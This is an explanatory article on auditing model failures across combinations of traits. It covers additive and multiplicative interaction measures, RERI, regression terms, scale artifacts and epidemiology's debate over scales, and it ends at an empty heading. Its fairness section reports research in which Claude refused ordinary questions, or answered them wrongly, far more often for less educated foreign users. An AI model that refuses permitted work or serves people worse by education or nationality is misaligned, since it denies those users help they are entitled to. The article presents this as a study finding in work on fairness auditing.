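# Detecting model failures concentrated in combinations of traits: choosing the scale of interaction and controlling false discoveries

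## What it means for failures to concentrate in a combination of traits

Evaluators of machine-learning models usually report how often a model fails overall, and many break the figure down by one trait at a time, such as sex, language or document length. This can hide failures that occur mostly in cases that combine several traits. Researchers study such failures under the names intersectional fairness and subgroup auditing. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) describes a well-known case in which programs that guess a person's gender had wider accuracy gaps for Black women than for women or Black people as a whole. The methods for finding such gaps come largely from epidemiology, where researchers have long studied whether two exposures do more harm together than separately, and from the statistics of running many tests at once.

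### A running example

In a hypothetical example, a clinic uses a language model to sort patients' messages. An evaluator collects messages that doctors agree are urgent and counts a failure each time the model marks one as routine. The evaluator knows whether each writer's first language is English and whether they are older or younger than 65. The failure rates are as follows.

| | Native writers | Non-native writers |
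|---|---|---|
| Younger | 2% | 4% |
| Older | 5% | 10% |

A trait is any attribute by which the evaluator groups cases, here age and first language. A subgroup is the set of cases that share a combination of trait values, such as messages from older non-native writers, and corresponds to one cell of the table. Its failure rate is the share of its cases on which the model makes the error. A disparity is the gap between a subgroup's failure rate and that of a comparison group. The failure rate for older non-native writers is 8 percentage points higher than for younger native writers, or five times as high. The disparity would be smaller if the comparison were with the average of all patients, and would depend on how many patients of each kind the clinic has.

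A main effect is the change in failure rate associated with one trait, regardless of the other traits. Compared with the comparison group, non-native writing adds 2 points and older age adds 3. If those effects were the same in every combination, the failure rate for older non-native writers would be 7%, but the rate in the table is 10%. An interaction is a departure from what the separate effects predict, in this case 3 points. That prediction assumes that effects add. The same rates can also be compared as ratios. Non-native writing then doubles the rate and older age multiplies it by 2.5, which predicts exactly 10% and leaves no interaction.

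The figures are made up, but the language effect is plausible. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) ran 34 open-weight models on English prompts of varying fluency and found that responses to the least fluent prompts were substantially worse than responses to the most fluent. In the simulated consultations of *MedRoundsQA* (2026), diagnostic accuracy fell when the patient's English was weaker, even though the clinical content stayed the same.

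### Fair on each trait, unfair on the combination

In the clinic's table, checking either trait alone would at least raise suspicion. With equal numbers in all four cells, the evaluator would see failure rates of 3% for younger writers and 7.5% for older writers, or 3.5% for native and 7% for non-native writers. Neither check would show the 10% rate among older non-native writers. Single-trait checks can do worse than this, as in the following invented set of 10,000 urgent messages.

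| | Native writers | Non-native writers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 340 of 8,100 (4.2%) | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 360 of 9,000 (4%) |
| Older | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| All | 360 of 9,000 (4%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 400 of 10,000 (4%) |

The model misses one in five urgent messages from older non-native writers, but an audit by age or language alone doesn't reveal this because the miss rate is 4% for every age group and every language group. The low rate among older native writers brings the average for all older writers down to 4%, and the low rate among younger non-native writers does the same for all non-native writers.

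Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe an extreme case in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Their hypothetical classifier gives a positive label to all Black men and white women and to nobody else. If the four combinations of race and gender are equally common, it labels half of each gender and half of each race positive, yet the rate within each combination is either 100% or 0%. They found milder violations of the same kind when they applied standard learning methods to real data.

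In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies in front of multiple-choice questions and counted how often language models refused to answer. Claude Opus, a 2024 model, refused 3.3% of questions for well-educated Americans, 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for well-educated foreigners and 10.9% for less educated foreigners. Being less educated or being foreign changed the refusal rate by at most half a percentage point on its own, but the combination roughly tripled it.

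Those biographies also differed in style and hobbies, so the researchers ran a tighter comparison with near-identical wording, changing only education and country. On science questions, Claude failed to give the right answer 5.9% of the time for the educated American, 5.2% for the educated Iranian, 8.3% for the less educated American and 30.7% for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in the same comparison. The test used only four biographies, and the researchers concede that their invented users are close to caricatures. Still, Claude's failure rate for the less educated Iranian is well above the rate of less than 8% predicted by either adding or multiplying the separate effects of education and country.

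The idea that a combination of traits can carry its own harm comes from law. Crenshaw (1989), in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex*, argued that Black women's experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", so an analysis of either one alone will miss it. One of her cases is a lawsuit that five Black women brought against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid off workers by seniority, every Black woman it had hired after 1970 lost her job. The court found no sex discrimination, because the company had hired white women during the years when it hired no Black women. It also dismissed the race claim, suggesting that the plaintiffs join another suit, and refused to consider a claim that combined race and sex.

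Crenshaw was writing about courts and people's lives, and did not propose a formula for rates. Reading "the sum" as a sum of differences is a later choice, which Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) call a working definition in *LLM GerryMandering*. The theory also does not imply that people with two disadvantaged traits always fare worst. In *Intersectionality in quantitative research*, a review of 707 papers, Bauer, Churchill and colleagues (2021) warn against that reading and treat intersectionality as a guide to which questions to ask, with the answers left open.

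The same arithmetic applies when the traits don't belong to people. Suppose a model extracts payment terms from contracts. It may do well on English documents of every type and on typed documents in every language, but fail on handwritten Hindi. The traits are language and document type, and the subgroup is "handwritten Hindi". Even in the clinic, fluency is strictly a trait of the message, since the same patient may write one message alone and the next with a daughter's help. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) varied only the input, retelling 1,000 medical exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices while keeping the original facts. They gave these versions to 12 open models, and the share of wrong answers rose from 36.5% to 46.2%. The patient versions were also longer and often added details, so voice may not be the only cause.

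### Three questions that audits confuse

The model serves older non-native writers in the clinic badly. It misses 10% of their urgent messages, compared with 2% for younger native writers. This would be a problem even if the two traits didn't interact, because the separate effects of age and non-native writing would still add up to a miss rate of 7%.

*Does it fail them more often than their traits separately predict?* By 3 points, if effects add. If they multiply, no.

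Whether a fix prevents more failures among older non-native writers than in other groups depends on the fix. Suppose the clinic rewrites every message in standard English before the model reads it, and this removes the effect of non-native writing. The failure rate falls from 10% to 5% among older non-native writers, which prevents 50 failures per thousand urgent messages. It falls from 4% to 2% among younger non-native writers, which prevents 20 per thousand, and native writers gain nothing. If the clinic instead repairs a software fault that loses one urgent message in a hundred regardless of who wrote it, that prevents ten failures per thousand in every group.

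A group with a higher failure rate can still have fewer failures in total. If older non-native writers send 100 of 10,000 urgent messages and younger native writers send 8,100, then halving every failure rate in the clinic's table prevents 5 failures in the first group and 81 in the second.

A table of failure rates also doesn't show what a fix will do, so someone has to test it. Singh and colleagues had 11 of their models restate each patient's account as a clinical summary and answer from that. Accuracy rose by 3.9 points on average on the patients' versions, which the fix was meant to help, but fell by 1.2 on the clinicians' versions, which didn't need it.

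Audits often mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another. Rahul and colleagues point out that a common rule is to report an intersectional effect whenever a combination has a higher failure rate than each of its traits alone. In the clinic, a combination with a 7% failure rate would satisfy that rule because 7% is above both 4% and 5%, even though the effects only add. The rule can also miss an interaction when traits have opposite effects. Suppose the comparison group fails at 6%, one trait raises the rate to 9%, and the other lowers it to 2%. If the effects add, the combination should fail at 5%. An observed rate of 8% would be 3 points higher than that, but the rule would not flag it because 8% is below 9%.

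Many published fairness metrics similarly fail to distinguish an interaction between traits from the separate effects of each trait. In *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (2025), Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions and controlled the source of the bias. Whether they strengthened the separate effects of race and gender or only the interaction, four metrics of intersectional fairness rose just as steadily. A high score therefore shows that subgroups differ, but not why. Conversely, a test for interaction can miss harm to a subgroup, as Rahul and colleagues caution about their own test.

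### What chance does to small subgroups

So far we have treated the rates as known, but in practice an evaluator estimates them by counting failures in a sample of messages. If the true rate for older non-native writers is 10% and the sample holds 100 of their messages, the count will fall between 5 and 16 about 95% of the time. This variation is called sampling noise. Halving the noise in the estimated rate takes four times as many messages.

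Statistical uncertainty is worst for combinations of traits, because each added trait divides the data into smaller groups. Crenshaw's article gives the example of *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, in which the court would not let a Black woman represent all women, so she had to rely on figures for Black women alone. Crenshaw judged that there were too few Black women for the plaintiff to show discrimination statistically, even with proof that qualified candidates existed. Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe the same difficulty in audits of algorithms and conclude that any approach to intersectional fairness has to account for statistical uncertainty.

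An evaluator can check whether a subgroup's failure rate exceeds a comparison group's by testing a null hypothesis, a statement that the evaluator tries to reject. Suppose the comparison group's rate is 2%, and the evaluator finds 5 failures in 100 messages from the subgroup. The null hypothesis is that the subgroup's rate is also 2%. If so, a sample of 100 messages would still contain 5 or more failures about 5% of the time. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. A large p-value doesn't establish that the rates are equal, because the sample may be too small to reveal a difference.

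Each question needs its own null hypothesis. For the question of bad service, the null hypothesis is that the subgroup fails as often as the comparison group. For the question of prediction, it is that the two traits do not interact. Rejecting the first hypothesis does not show whether the two traits interact.

A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives a range of rates compatible with the data. The usual 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 10 failures in 100 messages, it runs from about 5% to about 18%. This range excludes the comparison group's 2%, so the evaluator can already say that the model serves older non-native writers worse than that group. But it includes 7%, the rate expected if the effects of the two traits simply added, so the evaluator can't yet say whether the combined effect is larger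 than that sum. With 100 failures in 1,000 messages, the interval narrows to roughly 8% to 12%, which excludes 7%, though the 7% is itself a noisy estimate from three other cells.

Noise produces more false discoveries when an evaluator tests many subgroups. Many researchers reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. If an evaluator uses that threshold on 100 subgroups with nothing wrong in any of them, about five will look like discoveries. Drawing the subgroups after seeing the results makes false discoveries even more likely. Kearns and colleagues observe that one could then accuse any imperfect classifier of unfairness to the set of people it got wrong.

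The evaluator must therefore make two decisions before looking at the results. The first is the scale, meaning whether to expect the traits' separate effects to add or multiply. In the clinic example, this choice determines whether there is an interaction. The second is how to control false flags across all the subgroups tested. The evaluator can limit either the chance of any false flag or the share of flags that are false, and must also decide how strict to make that limit.

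## Computing interaction on each scale

An evaluator can measure the interaction between two traits in several ways from the same four failure rates. The failure rate is p00 for cases with neither trait, p10 for cases with only the first, p01 for cases with only the second, and p11 for cases with both. In the clinic, non-native writing is the first trait and older age is the second, so p00 is 0.02, p10 is 0.04, p01 is 0.05 and p11 is 0.10.

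### Four measures from the same four rates

If effects add, the predicted rate for cases with both traits is the reference rate p00 plus the two separate effects, p10 − p00 and p01 − p00. That comes to p10 + p01 − p00, or 7% in the clinic. Additive interaction is the observed rate minus this prediction:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 0.10 − 0.04 − 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.03

If effects multiply, each trait multiplies the reference rate by its own failure ratio, p10/p00 or p01/p00. The prediction is then p10 × p01 / p00, or 10% in the clinic. Dividing the observed rate by this prediction gives the ratio of failure ratios:

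(p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01) = (0.10 × 0.02) / (0.04 × 0.05) = 1

A value of 1 means no interaction, and a value above 1 means more failures than multiplying predicts. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014), a guide for epidemiologists, uses the same four rates to show that an interaction can exist on one scale and not on another.

Many evaluators report accuracy instead of failures, and on the multiplicative scale this changes the answer. The same calculation with success rates gives:

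((1 − p11) × (1 − p00)) / ((1 − p10) × (1 − p01)) = (0.90 × 0.98) / (0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 0.97

There was no interaction when we multiplied failure rates, but older non-native writers get about 3% fewer successes than multiplying success rates predicts. Additive interaction is the same size whether we count failures or successes, and only its sign changes, from +3 points to −3 points.

The fourth measure uses odds, which are failures divided by successes, p/(1 − p). Compared with younger native writers, the odds of failure are 2.04 times as high for younger non-native writers, 2.58 times as high for older native writers and 5.44 times as high for older non-native writers. The ratio of odds ratios is 5.44 / (2.04 × 2.58), or about 1.03. It always equals the ratio of failure ratios divided by the ratio of success ratios, here 1 / 0.97.

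| Scale | Value in the clinic | Value if there is no interaction | Failure rate it predicts for older non-native writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences | +3 points | 0 | 7% |
| Failure ratios | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Success ratios | 0.97 | 1 | 6.9% |
| Odds ratios | 1.03 | 1 | 9.7% |

When failures are rare, the four measures nearly reduce to two. The odds of failure are close to the failure rate, so odds ratios are close to failure ratios. Multiplying success rates that are all close to 1 is almost the same as adding up failures, so the success measure is about 1 minus the additive measure. For example, a success measure of 0.97 corresponds to an additive measure of about 0.03. At higher failure rates, all four can differ widely.

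The additive and multiplicative measures can show interaction in opposite directions. If older non-native writers had a failure rate of 9%, the additive interaction would be +2 points, but the ratio of failure ratios would be 0.9. The measures disagree in this way whenever that group's failure rate is between 7% and 10%. VanderWeele and Knol find the same pattern in lung-cancer rates by smoking and asbestos exposure.

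### Why interaction can't be absent on both scales

Whenever both traits affect the failure rate, there must be interaction on the additive scale, on the failure-ratio scale, or on both. To see why, suppose there is none on the failure-ratio scale, so that p11 = p10 × p01 / p00. Putting this into the additive formula gives:

p10 × p01 / p00 − p10 − p01 + p00 = (p10 − p00) × (p01 − p00) / p00

The right-hand side is the product of the two separate effects divided by the reference rate. It is zero only if one trait has no effect on its own. In the clinic it is 0.02 × 0.03 / 0.02 = 0.03, the same 3 points as before.

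The result also gives the sign of the additive interaction when the effects of two traits multiply exactly. The interaction is positive if both traits raise the failure rate and negative if one raises it and the other lowers it.

VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is uninteresting in itself, since it only means that both traits have some effect. Readers therefore learn little more than that from an audit that reports "an interaction" without naming the scale.

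The proof doesn't apply to every pair of scales. For example, if the failure rate is 20% with neither trait, 50% with either one alone and 80% with both, the effects add exactly, because each trait adds 30 percentage points. The odds also multiply exactly, since each trait alone multiplies them by 4 and the two together multiply them by 16. But the ratio of failure ratios is 0.64, not the 1 that would indicate no interaction on that scale.

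### Additive interaction when only ratios are available

Sometimes an evaluator has ratios but no rates, for example because a published audit reports only that one group fails five times as often as another. Additive interaction is then impossible to compute, but ratios are enough to find additive interaction divided by the reference rate. Epidemiologists call this the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI:

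RERI = p11/p00 − p10/p00 − p01/p00 + 1 = 5 − 2 − 2.5 + 1 = 1.5

The clinic's additive interaction is thus 1.5 times its reference rate of 2%, which is 3 points.

RERI has the same sign as the additive interaction because the reference rate is always positive, but its size also depends on the reference rate. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of men with risks of 2%, 3%, 3% and 6% and women with risks of 1%, 2%, 2% and 5%. The additive interaction is 2 percentage points for both, but RERI is 1 for the men and 2 for the women.

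Additive interaction and RERI can also rank two clinics in opposite orders. A second clinic with failure rates of 10%, 15%, 15% and 26% would have an additive interaction of 6 points, twice that of the first clinic, but a RERI of only 0.6, compared with 1.5 in the first. The choice of measure also matters when an evaluator compares two versions of a model. If an update cut every failure rate in the first clinic to a fifth of its original value, the additive interaction would shrink from 3 points to 0.6, while RERI would stay at 1.5.

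The synergy index is the joint effect of two traits divided by the sum of their separate effects. A value of 1 means that the joint effect equals that sum. Older non-native writers have a failure rate 8 points above the reference, and the separate effects are 2 and 3 points, so the index is 8/5, or 1.6.

The index is misleading when one trait lowers the failure rate. In the earlier example of traits with opposite effects (rates of 6%, 9%, 2% and 8%), the additive interaction is +3 points. But the joint effect is +2 points and the separate effects sum to −1, so the index is −2, which looks like a negative interaction. RERI is +0.5, which has the correct sign. VanderWeele and Knol advise against reporting the index when the sum of the separate effects is negative.

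The attributable proportion is the share of the combined group's failure rate that is due to interaction. For older non-native writers, it is 3 of the 10 points, or 30%. A variant leaves out the reference rate and divides by the joint effect, which gives 3 of 8 points, or 37.5%. Non-native writing alone accounts for 25% of the joint effect, and age alone for the remaining 37.5%.

### What the product term in a regression measures

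Evaluators usually estimate interaction with a regression, an equation that predicts failure from the traits. Let x be 1 for non-native writers and 0 for native writers, and let y be 1 for older writers and 0 for younger ones. The product x × y is 1 only for older non-native writers, so its coefficient captures what the separate terms for x and y leave unexplained about that group. The meaning of this coefficient depends on the type of regression.

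| Regression | What it models as a sum of terms | What the product coefficient measures | Value in the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The failure rate | Additive interaction | 0.03 |
| Log-linear | The logarithm of the failure rate | Logarithm of the ratio of failure ratios | 0 |
| Logistic | The logarithm of the odds | Logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios | 0.033 |

All three regressions reproduce the clinic's four rates exactly, so the evaluator can't use goodness of fit to choose between them. The linear and logistic coefficients happen to be close here, but if older non-native writers had a failure rate of 9%, the linear coefficient would be +0.02 and the logistic one −0.08.

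Evaluators often choose logistic regression for convenience. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) call linear models a simple way to check whether risks add, but note that the software sometimes fails to find a solution. Logistic models keep predicted rates between 0% and 100%, but, as VanderWeele and Knol explain, linear and log-linear models can predict rates outside that range, which causes trouble when the regression includes further variables.

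A logistic product term does not directly measure additive interaction. If older non-native writers had a failure rate of 9.7%, the logistic coefficient would be about zero, but the rate would be 2.7 points above the additive prediction. Finding no logistic interaction therefore doesn't show that the effects are additive, and if both traits raise the failure rate and failures are fairly rare, it usually means that they aren't.

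Adding more variables widens the gap between the two measures. Suppose the clinic's rates so far describe short messages, and long messages have three times the odds of failure in every group. The failure rates for long messages are then 5.8%, 11.1%, 13.6% and 25%. The additive interaction doubles to 6 percentage points, but the logistic product coefficient is the same for short and long messages. To find the additive interaction, the evaluator has to convert the logistic model's predictions back into failure rates and apply the additive formula to them.

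Another common method is to put the odds ratios from a logistic regression into the formula for RERI in place of the failure ratios. In the clinic this gives 1.8 instead of 1.5. VanderWeele and Knol accept this substitution when the outcome is rare in every cell, and mention 10% as a common threshold. Skrondal, in *Interaction as Departure from Additivity in Case-Control Studies*, cautions that such measures have further problems when the regression includes variables such as age and gender.

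Kalilani and Atashili, in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, tested how large the error from substituting odds ratios for risk ratios can get by simulating 100,000 combinations of rates in which each trait alone doubled the risk. When the effects added exactly and the reference rate was 30%, the true RERI was 0, but the version based on odds ratios was 15. The attributable proportion was the least sensitive to the substitution overall.

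They also report that the substitution never made a negative interaction look positive, but this doesn't hold in general. If the failure rate is 30% with neither trait, 60% with either trait alone and 85% with both, the true RERI is about −0.17 and the version based on odds ratios is about 7.2. Language models often have failure rates this high on hard tests, so an evaluator who has the rates should use them directly.

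### Interactions that a change of scale removes

Taking logarithms of the clinic's four rates removes the interaction, because multiplying rates corresponds to adding their logarithms. An interaction is removable if some rescaling makes the effects add exactly while keeping the rates in the same order.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, illustrate this with a 100 km drive. Going from 40 to 50 km/h and from 60 to 70 km/h are equal increases in speed, but the first saves 30 minutes and the second only about 14. There is therefore an interaction in travel time but not in speed.

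The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus brought the problem to the attention of memory researchers in *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978). He imagined an experiment in which people's chance of recalling something fell faster in one condition than in another. This would not establish that they forgot faster in that condition, because recall only reflects the quality of the stored information, and nobody knows the exact curve that links the two. Loftus drew four possible curves. With two of them, information also decayed faster in that condition. With another it decayed equally fast in both, and with the last it decayed more slowly.

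Evaluators take the same risk when they infer from failure rates how hard a message is for the model. At the clinic, older non-native writers get wrong answers more often than adding the separate effects of age and language would predict, but this doesn't show that age and language make each other's difficulties worse inside the model.

A crossover interaction, in which a trait raises the failure rate in one group and lowers it in another, remains under any rescaling that keeps the rates in order, because such a rescaling also keeps the direction of every effect. For example, if non-native writing raises the failure rate among younger writers and lowers it among older ones, its effects on the two groups have opposite signs on every such scale. They can't be equal, so there is always an interaction.

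The earlier set of 10,000 messages, which looked fair on each trait separately, contains a crossover. Non-native writing lowered the failure rate among younger writers and raised it among older ones. This is an interaction whichever scale the evaluator chooses.

A crossover may appear in the effect of only one of the two traits. For example, if the failure rate is 2% for younger native writers, 4% for younger non-native writers, 6% for older native writers and 5% for older non-native writers, age raises failures in both language groups. But non-native writers fail more often than native writers in the younger group and less often in the older group.

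*A Tutorial on Interaction* points out that crossovers affect decisions even when resources are unlimited, because some groups are better off without the treatment. The clinical summaries that Singh and colleagues tested, for example, raised accuracy on the patients' versions of a case and lowered it on the clinicians' versions. If a fix instead helps every group to some degree, a clinic with enough resources can apply it to everyone.

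Crossovers seem to be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues examined 66 statistically significant interactions from a year of articles in *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as nonremovable. In many of the rest, one factor appeared to have no effect in one of the groups. No rescaling could remove such an interaction if that effect were exactly zero, but Wagenmakers and colleagues call these cases borderline because failing to detect an effect doesn't show that it is zero.

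Claude's results in the four-biography test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues raise a similar difficulty. Being Iranian slightly lowered its failure rate for educated users and greatly raised it for less educated ones. The observed rates therefore show a crossover, but the drop of 0.7 points may be due to chance. If the true effect for educated users is a small increase, some scale would remove the interaction, though it would have to be a strange scale because the less educated Iranian user's rate of 30.7% is so far above the others.

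Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, warn against removing an interaction by measuring effects on a scale that nobody can interpret. The cube root of an outcome, for example, makes sense if the outcome is a volume but usually not otherwise. They also warn against accepting only crossovers as real, which would miss many interactions that matter. The clinic's 3-point interaction can be removed by changing the scale, but it still represents 30 missed messages per thousand urgent ones from older non-native writers.

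### Floors, ceilings and rounding

Failure rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, and these limits can create interaction by themselves. Suppose a model fails on 40% of cases with neither trait and on 75% of cases with either one alone. Adding both 35-point increases to the 40% baseline gives an expected failure rate of 110% for cases with both traits. Even if the model fails on every one of those cases, the additive interaction is −10 points.

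A floor can have the opposite effect. Suppose each message has a difficulty score, and the model makes no mistakes up to a score of 4. Above 4, its failure rate rises by 5 percentage points for each point of difficulty. A message with neither trait has a score of 0, and each trait adds 3.

| | Neither trait | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Failure rate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

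The difficulties add exactly, but the failure rates show an interaction of 10 points. No rescaling of the failure rates would remove it, because the floor gives three groups of unequal difficulty the same failure rate of zero. For this reason, Wagenmakers and colleagues advise against claiming a nonremovable interaction when one of the conditions is too easy or too hard. The model does fail 10% of the time for people with both traits, so the harm to them is real. But the evaluator can't infer that one trait worsens the effect of the other, and a harder test might show that each trait raises the failure rate on its own.

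A pass mark can create an interaction even when every rate is well away from the limits. Suppose the clinic's model gives each urgent message an urgency score and marks it as routine if the score is too low. Suppose also that scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, and that each trait lowers the average score by a fixed amount, so the two effects on the score add. The rates of 2%, 4% and 5% then imply a failure rate of about 9% for older non-native writers. The pass mark alone would account for 2 of the 3 points of additive interaction.

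Rounding has a similar effect on ratings. The additive formula also works with average scores in place of failure rates. Suppose raters rate the harmfulness of a model's answers from 1 to 5, and the true levels of harm are as follows.

| | Neither trait | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level of harm | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Rounded rating | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The true levels have no interaction, since 2.6 − 2.3 − 2.3 + 2.0 = 0. After rounding, the interaction is a full point, and neither trait seems to have any effect on its own. The distortion is usually smaller when answers within each group vary a lot, because some scores round up and others round down. But it doesn't always disappear. Rahul and colleagues rounded exactly additive data to the whole-number answers of a questionnaire and found interactions. An evaluator who has the unrounded scores can compute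 the interaction on those as well to see how much of it comes from the rating scale.

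## What epidemiologists argued about the scale

In the 1970s and 1980s, epidemiologists disagreed about how to tell whether two causes of a disease interact. Lung cancer in people exposed to both tobacco smoke and asbestos was a typical case. VanderWeele and Knol take the following risks from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.0011 | 0.0067 |
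| Smokers | 0.0095 | 0.0450 |

If the two effects added, smokers exposed to asbestos would have a risk of 0.0151. Their actual risk is 0.0450, so the additive interaction is +0.0299, or about 30 extra cases per thousand people. If the effects multiplied, the risk would be 0.0579. The actual risk is 0.78 times that, so the multiplicative interaction is negative. Two researchers could therefore calculate correctly and still disagree about whether asbestos does more harm to smokers than to non-smokers, because they used different scales.

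Epidemiologists disagreed partly about what "interaction" meant. In 1980, Rothman, Greenland and Walker distinguished four meanings: a product term in a regression, causes that depend on each other in the body, effects on the number of cases in a population, and effects that matter to one person's decision. They argued that both health services and patients should use the additive scale to make decisions.

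### Counting the cases prevented

A health service with limited resources usually wants to help as many people as it can. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with 100 doses of a drug and the same four figures as in the clinic's table, here used as chances of recovery. The drug raises the chance of recovery from 2% to 5% in patients with genotype A and from 4% to 10% in patients with genotype B. The 100 doses would therefore cure three extra people with genotype A or six with genotype B. But the drug multiplies the chance of recovery by 2.5 in both groups, so the ratios don't show which group would benefit more.

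The ratio can even be larger in the group that benefits less. If the drug raised the recovery rate in genotype B from 4% to only 9%, it would multiply those patients' chance of recovery by 2.25, compared with 2.5 for genotype A. Yet 100 doses would still cure five extra people in genotype B and only three in genotype A.

The same happens with asbestos. It multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 6.1 in non-smokers and by only 4.7 in smokers. But if removing it from people's homes undid its effect, the removal would prevent 5.6 cases per thousand non-smokers and 35.5 per thousand smokers.

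Data on blood-pressure drugs in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) provide another real example. Treatment multiplied the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6, both in patients whose untreated risk was 1.5% and in patients whose untreated risk was 20%. To prevent one stroke, doctors would have to treat 167 lower-risk patients but only 13 higher-risk patients.

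A constant ratio can also give individuals false reassurance. People with factor V Leiden, a mutation that makes blood clot more easily, have about seven times the usual risk of a clot in a vein. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a clot by about the same factor in women with and without the mutation, so they add about seven times as much risk for women who have it. VanderWeele and Knol warn that a woman who sees only the constant ratio might conclude that the mutation doesn't matter when she decides whether to take the pill.

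The argument from prevented cases assumes that treating a person costs the same in each group, and that the figures measure the real effect of whatever the health service would change. The trait that defines the groups doesn't have to be a cause, though. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a housing program for homeless adults that might reduce hospital stays more among people with part-time work. The organizers could use such a result to decide whom to house first, but they couldn't conclude that finding jobs for the others would make housing help them more, because employment might only be a sign of better mental health.

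### Cases that need both causes

In 1976, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman proposed a model of causation that gave researchers a different reason to add risks. In this model, a person falls ill when all the conditions in any one sufficient set are present. Epidemiologists draw each set as a pie and each condition as a slice. A pie may contain smoking, asbestos, both or neither. A person whose only complete pie contains both exposures would have stayed well if either had been absent.

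If neither exposure ever protects anyone, we can tell from the table of risks that such people exist. Anyone who falls ill after both exposures without needing both would also have fallen ill after smoking alone or after asbestos alone. Out of a thousand people, 9.5 would fall ill after smoking alone and 6.7 after asbestos alone. Both groups include the 1.1 people who would fall ill anyway, so together they contain at most 9.5 + 6.7 − 1.1 = 15.1 people. The actual number who fall ill after both exposures is 45, so at least 29.9 people per thousand needed both.

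The conclusion hardly changes if the exposures protect some people. In that case the two groups might not overlap at all, but together they would still contain at most 16.2 people, leaving at least 28.8 who needed both exposures.

Greenland (1993), in *Basic Problems in Interaction Assessment*, gives the general rule that the joint effect of two harmful exposures on risk can exceed the sum of their separate effects only if the exposures act together in at least some people. The rule requires the groups being compared to be otherwise similar. If the smokers who worked with asbestos also breathed in other harmful dusts, those dusts could account for some of the excess.

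The rule doesn't work in reverse, because risks can add exactly even when many people need both causes to fall ill. For example, two towns could each have 100 people, none of whom falls ill without exposure to substance A or B. In Northtown, 50 people fall ill whenever they are exposed to A, and the other 50 whenever they are exposed to B. In Southtown, 50 people fall ill if they are exposed to either substance, and the other 50 only if they are exposed to both. Either town would have 50 cases if everyone were exposed to only one substance, and 100 if everyone were exposed to both. The risks are therefore identical in the two towns, even though half the people in Southtown need both substances to fall ill and nobody in Northtown does.

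Epidemiologists used to call an excess over the additive prediction "biological interaction", and some have since proposed dropping the term. One reason is that little can be inferred from the excess about what happens in the body. Suppose a tumor requires an early change in a cell and then a late one. Smoking doubles the chance of the early change, and asbestos doubles the chance of the late one. Either exposure alone doubles the risk of cancer and both together quadruple it, whereas the additive prediction is a tripling. Some people therefore needed both exposures to develop cancer, but neither substance altered the effect of the other, and the exposures could even have been decades apart. The explanation that accompanies the widely used reporting guidelines *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* cautions that neither an additive nor a multiplicative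 model points to a particular biological mechanism.

The result also depends on which quantity the researcher adds up. Greenland imagines a man who develops lung cancer at 55 after decades of exposure to radon, a radioactive gas, and to his wife's cigarette smoke. With neither exposure he would have developed it at 85, with radon alone at 70 and with smoke alone at 65. He needed both exposures to have cancer at 55. Measured in healthy years lost, though, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects. He would have lost 15 years to radon alone and 20 to smoke alone, a total of 35, but he lost 30 to the two together.

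### The case for ratios

Epidemiologists usually assess interaction on the multiplicative scale. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, suggest that this may be partly because case-control studies are so common. In these studies, researchers recruit people who have a disease and compare them with people who don't. Because the researchers decide how many of each to recruit, they usually can't tell from the data how common the disease is, but they can calculate odds ratios. Having only odds ratios is not much of a reason to ignore the additive scale, since RERI can be calculated from ratios alone.

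Another argument was that ratios seemed a better guide to causation than differences. VanderWeele and Knol report that Poole (2010) traced this argument to a 1959 paper on smoking by Cornfield and colleagues. Epidemiologists regarded an exposure's association with one disease in particular as a sign of causation. On the relative scale, smoking was strongly associated with lung cancer but not with other diseases, while on the absolute scale its association with other diseases seemed about as strong. To use invented figures, if smoking raised yearly deaths per 10,000 people from 1 to 10 for lung cancer and from 50 to 59 for heart disease, the difference would be nine deaths for each disease, but the ratio would be 10 for lung cancer and only 1.18 for heart disease.

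Poole answered that the more useful measure for judging causation depends on the setting. Smoking does cause heart disease, so a low ratio can accompany a real effect, and in the invented figures the nine extra heart deaths matter as much as the nine extra lung cancer deaths. Cornfield's argument was also about the effect of a single exposure. VanderWeele and Knol mention that it might extend to interactions, but showing that smoking causes cancer is different from showing how its effect combines with that of asbestos.

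### Do ratios vary less between studies?

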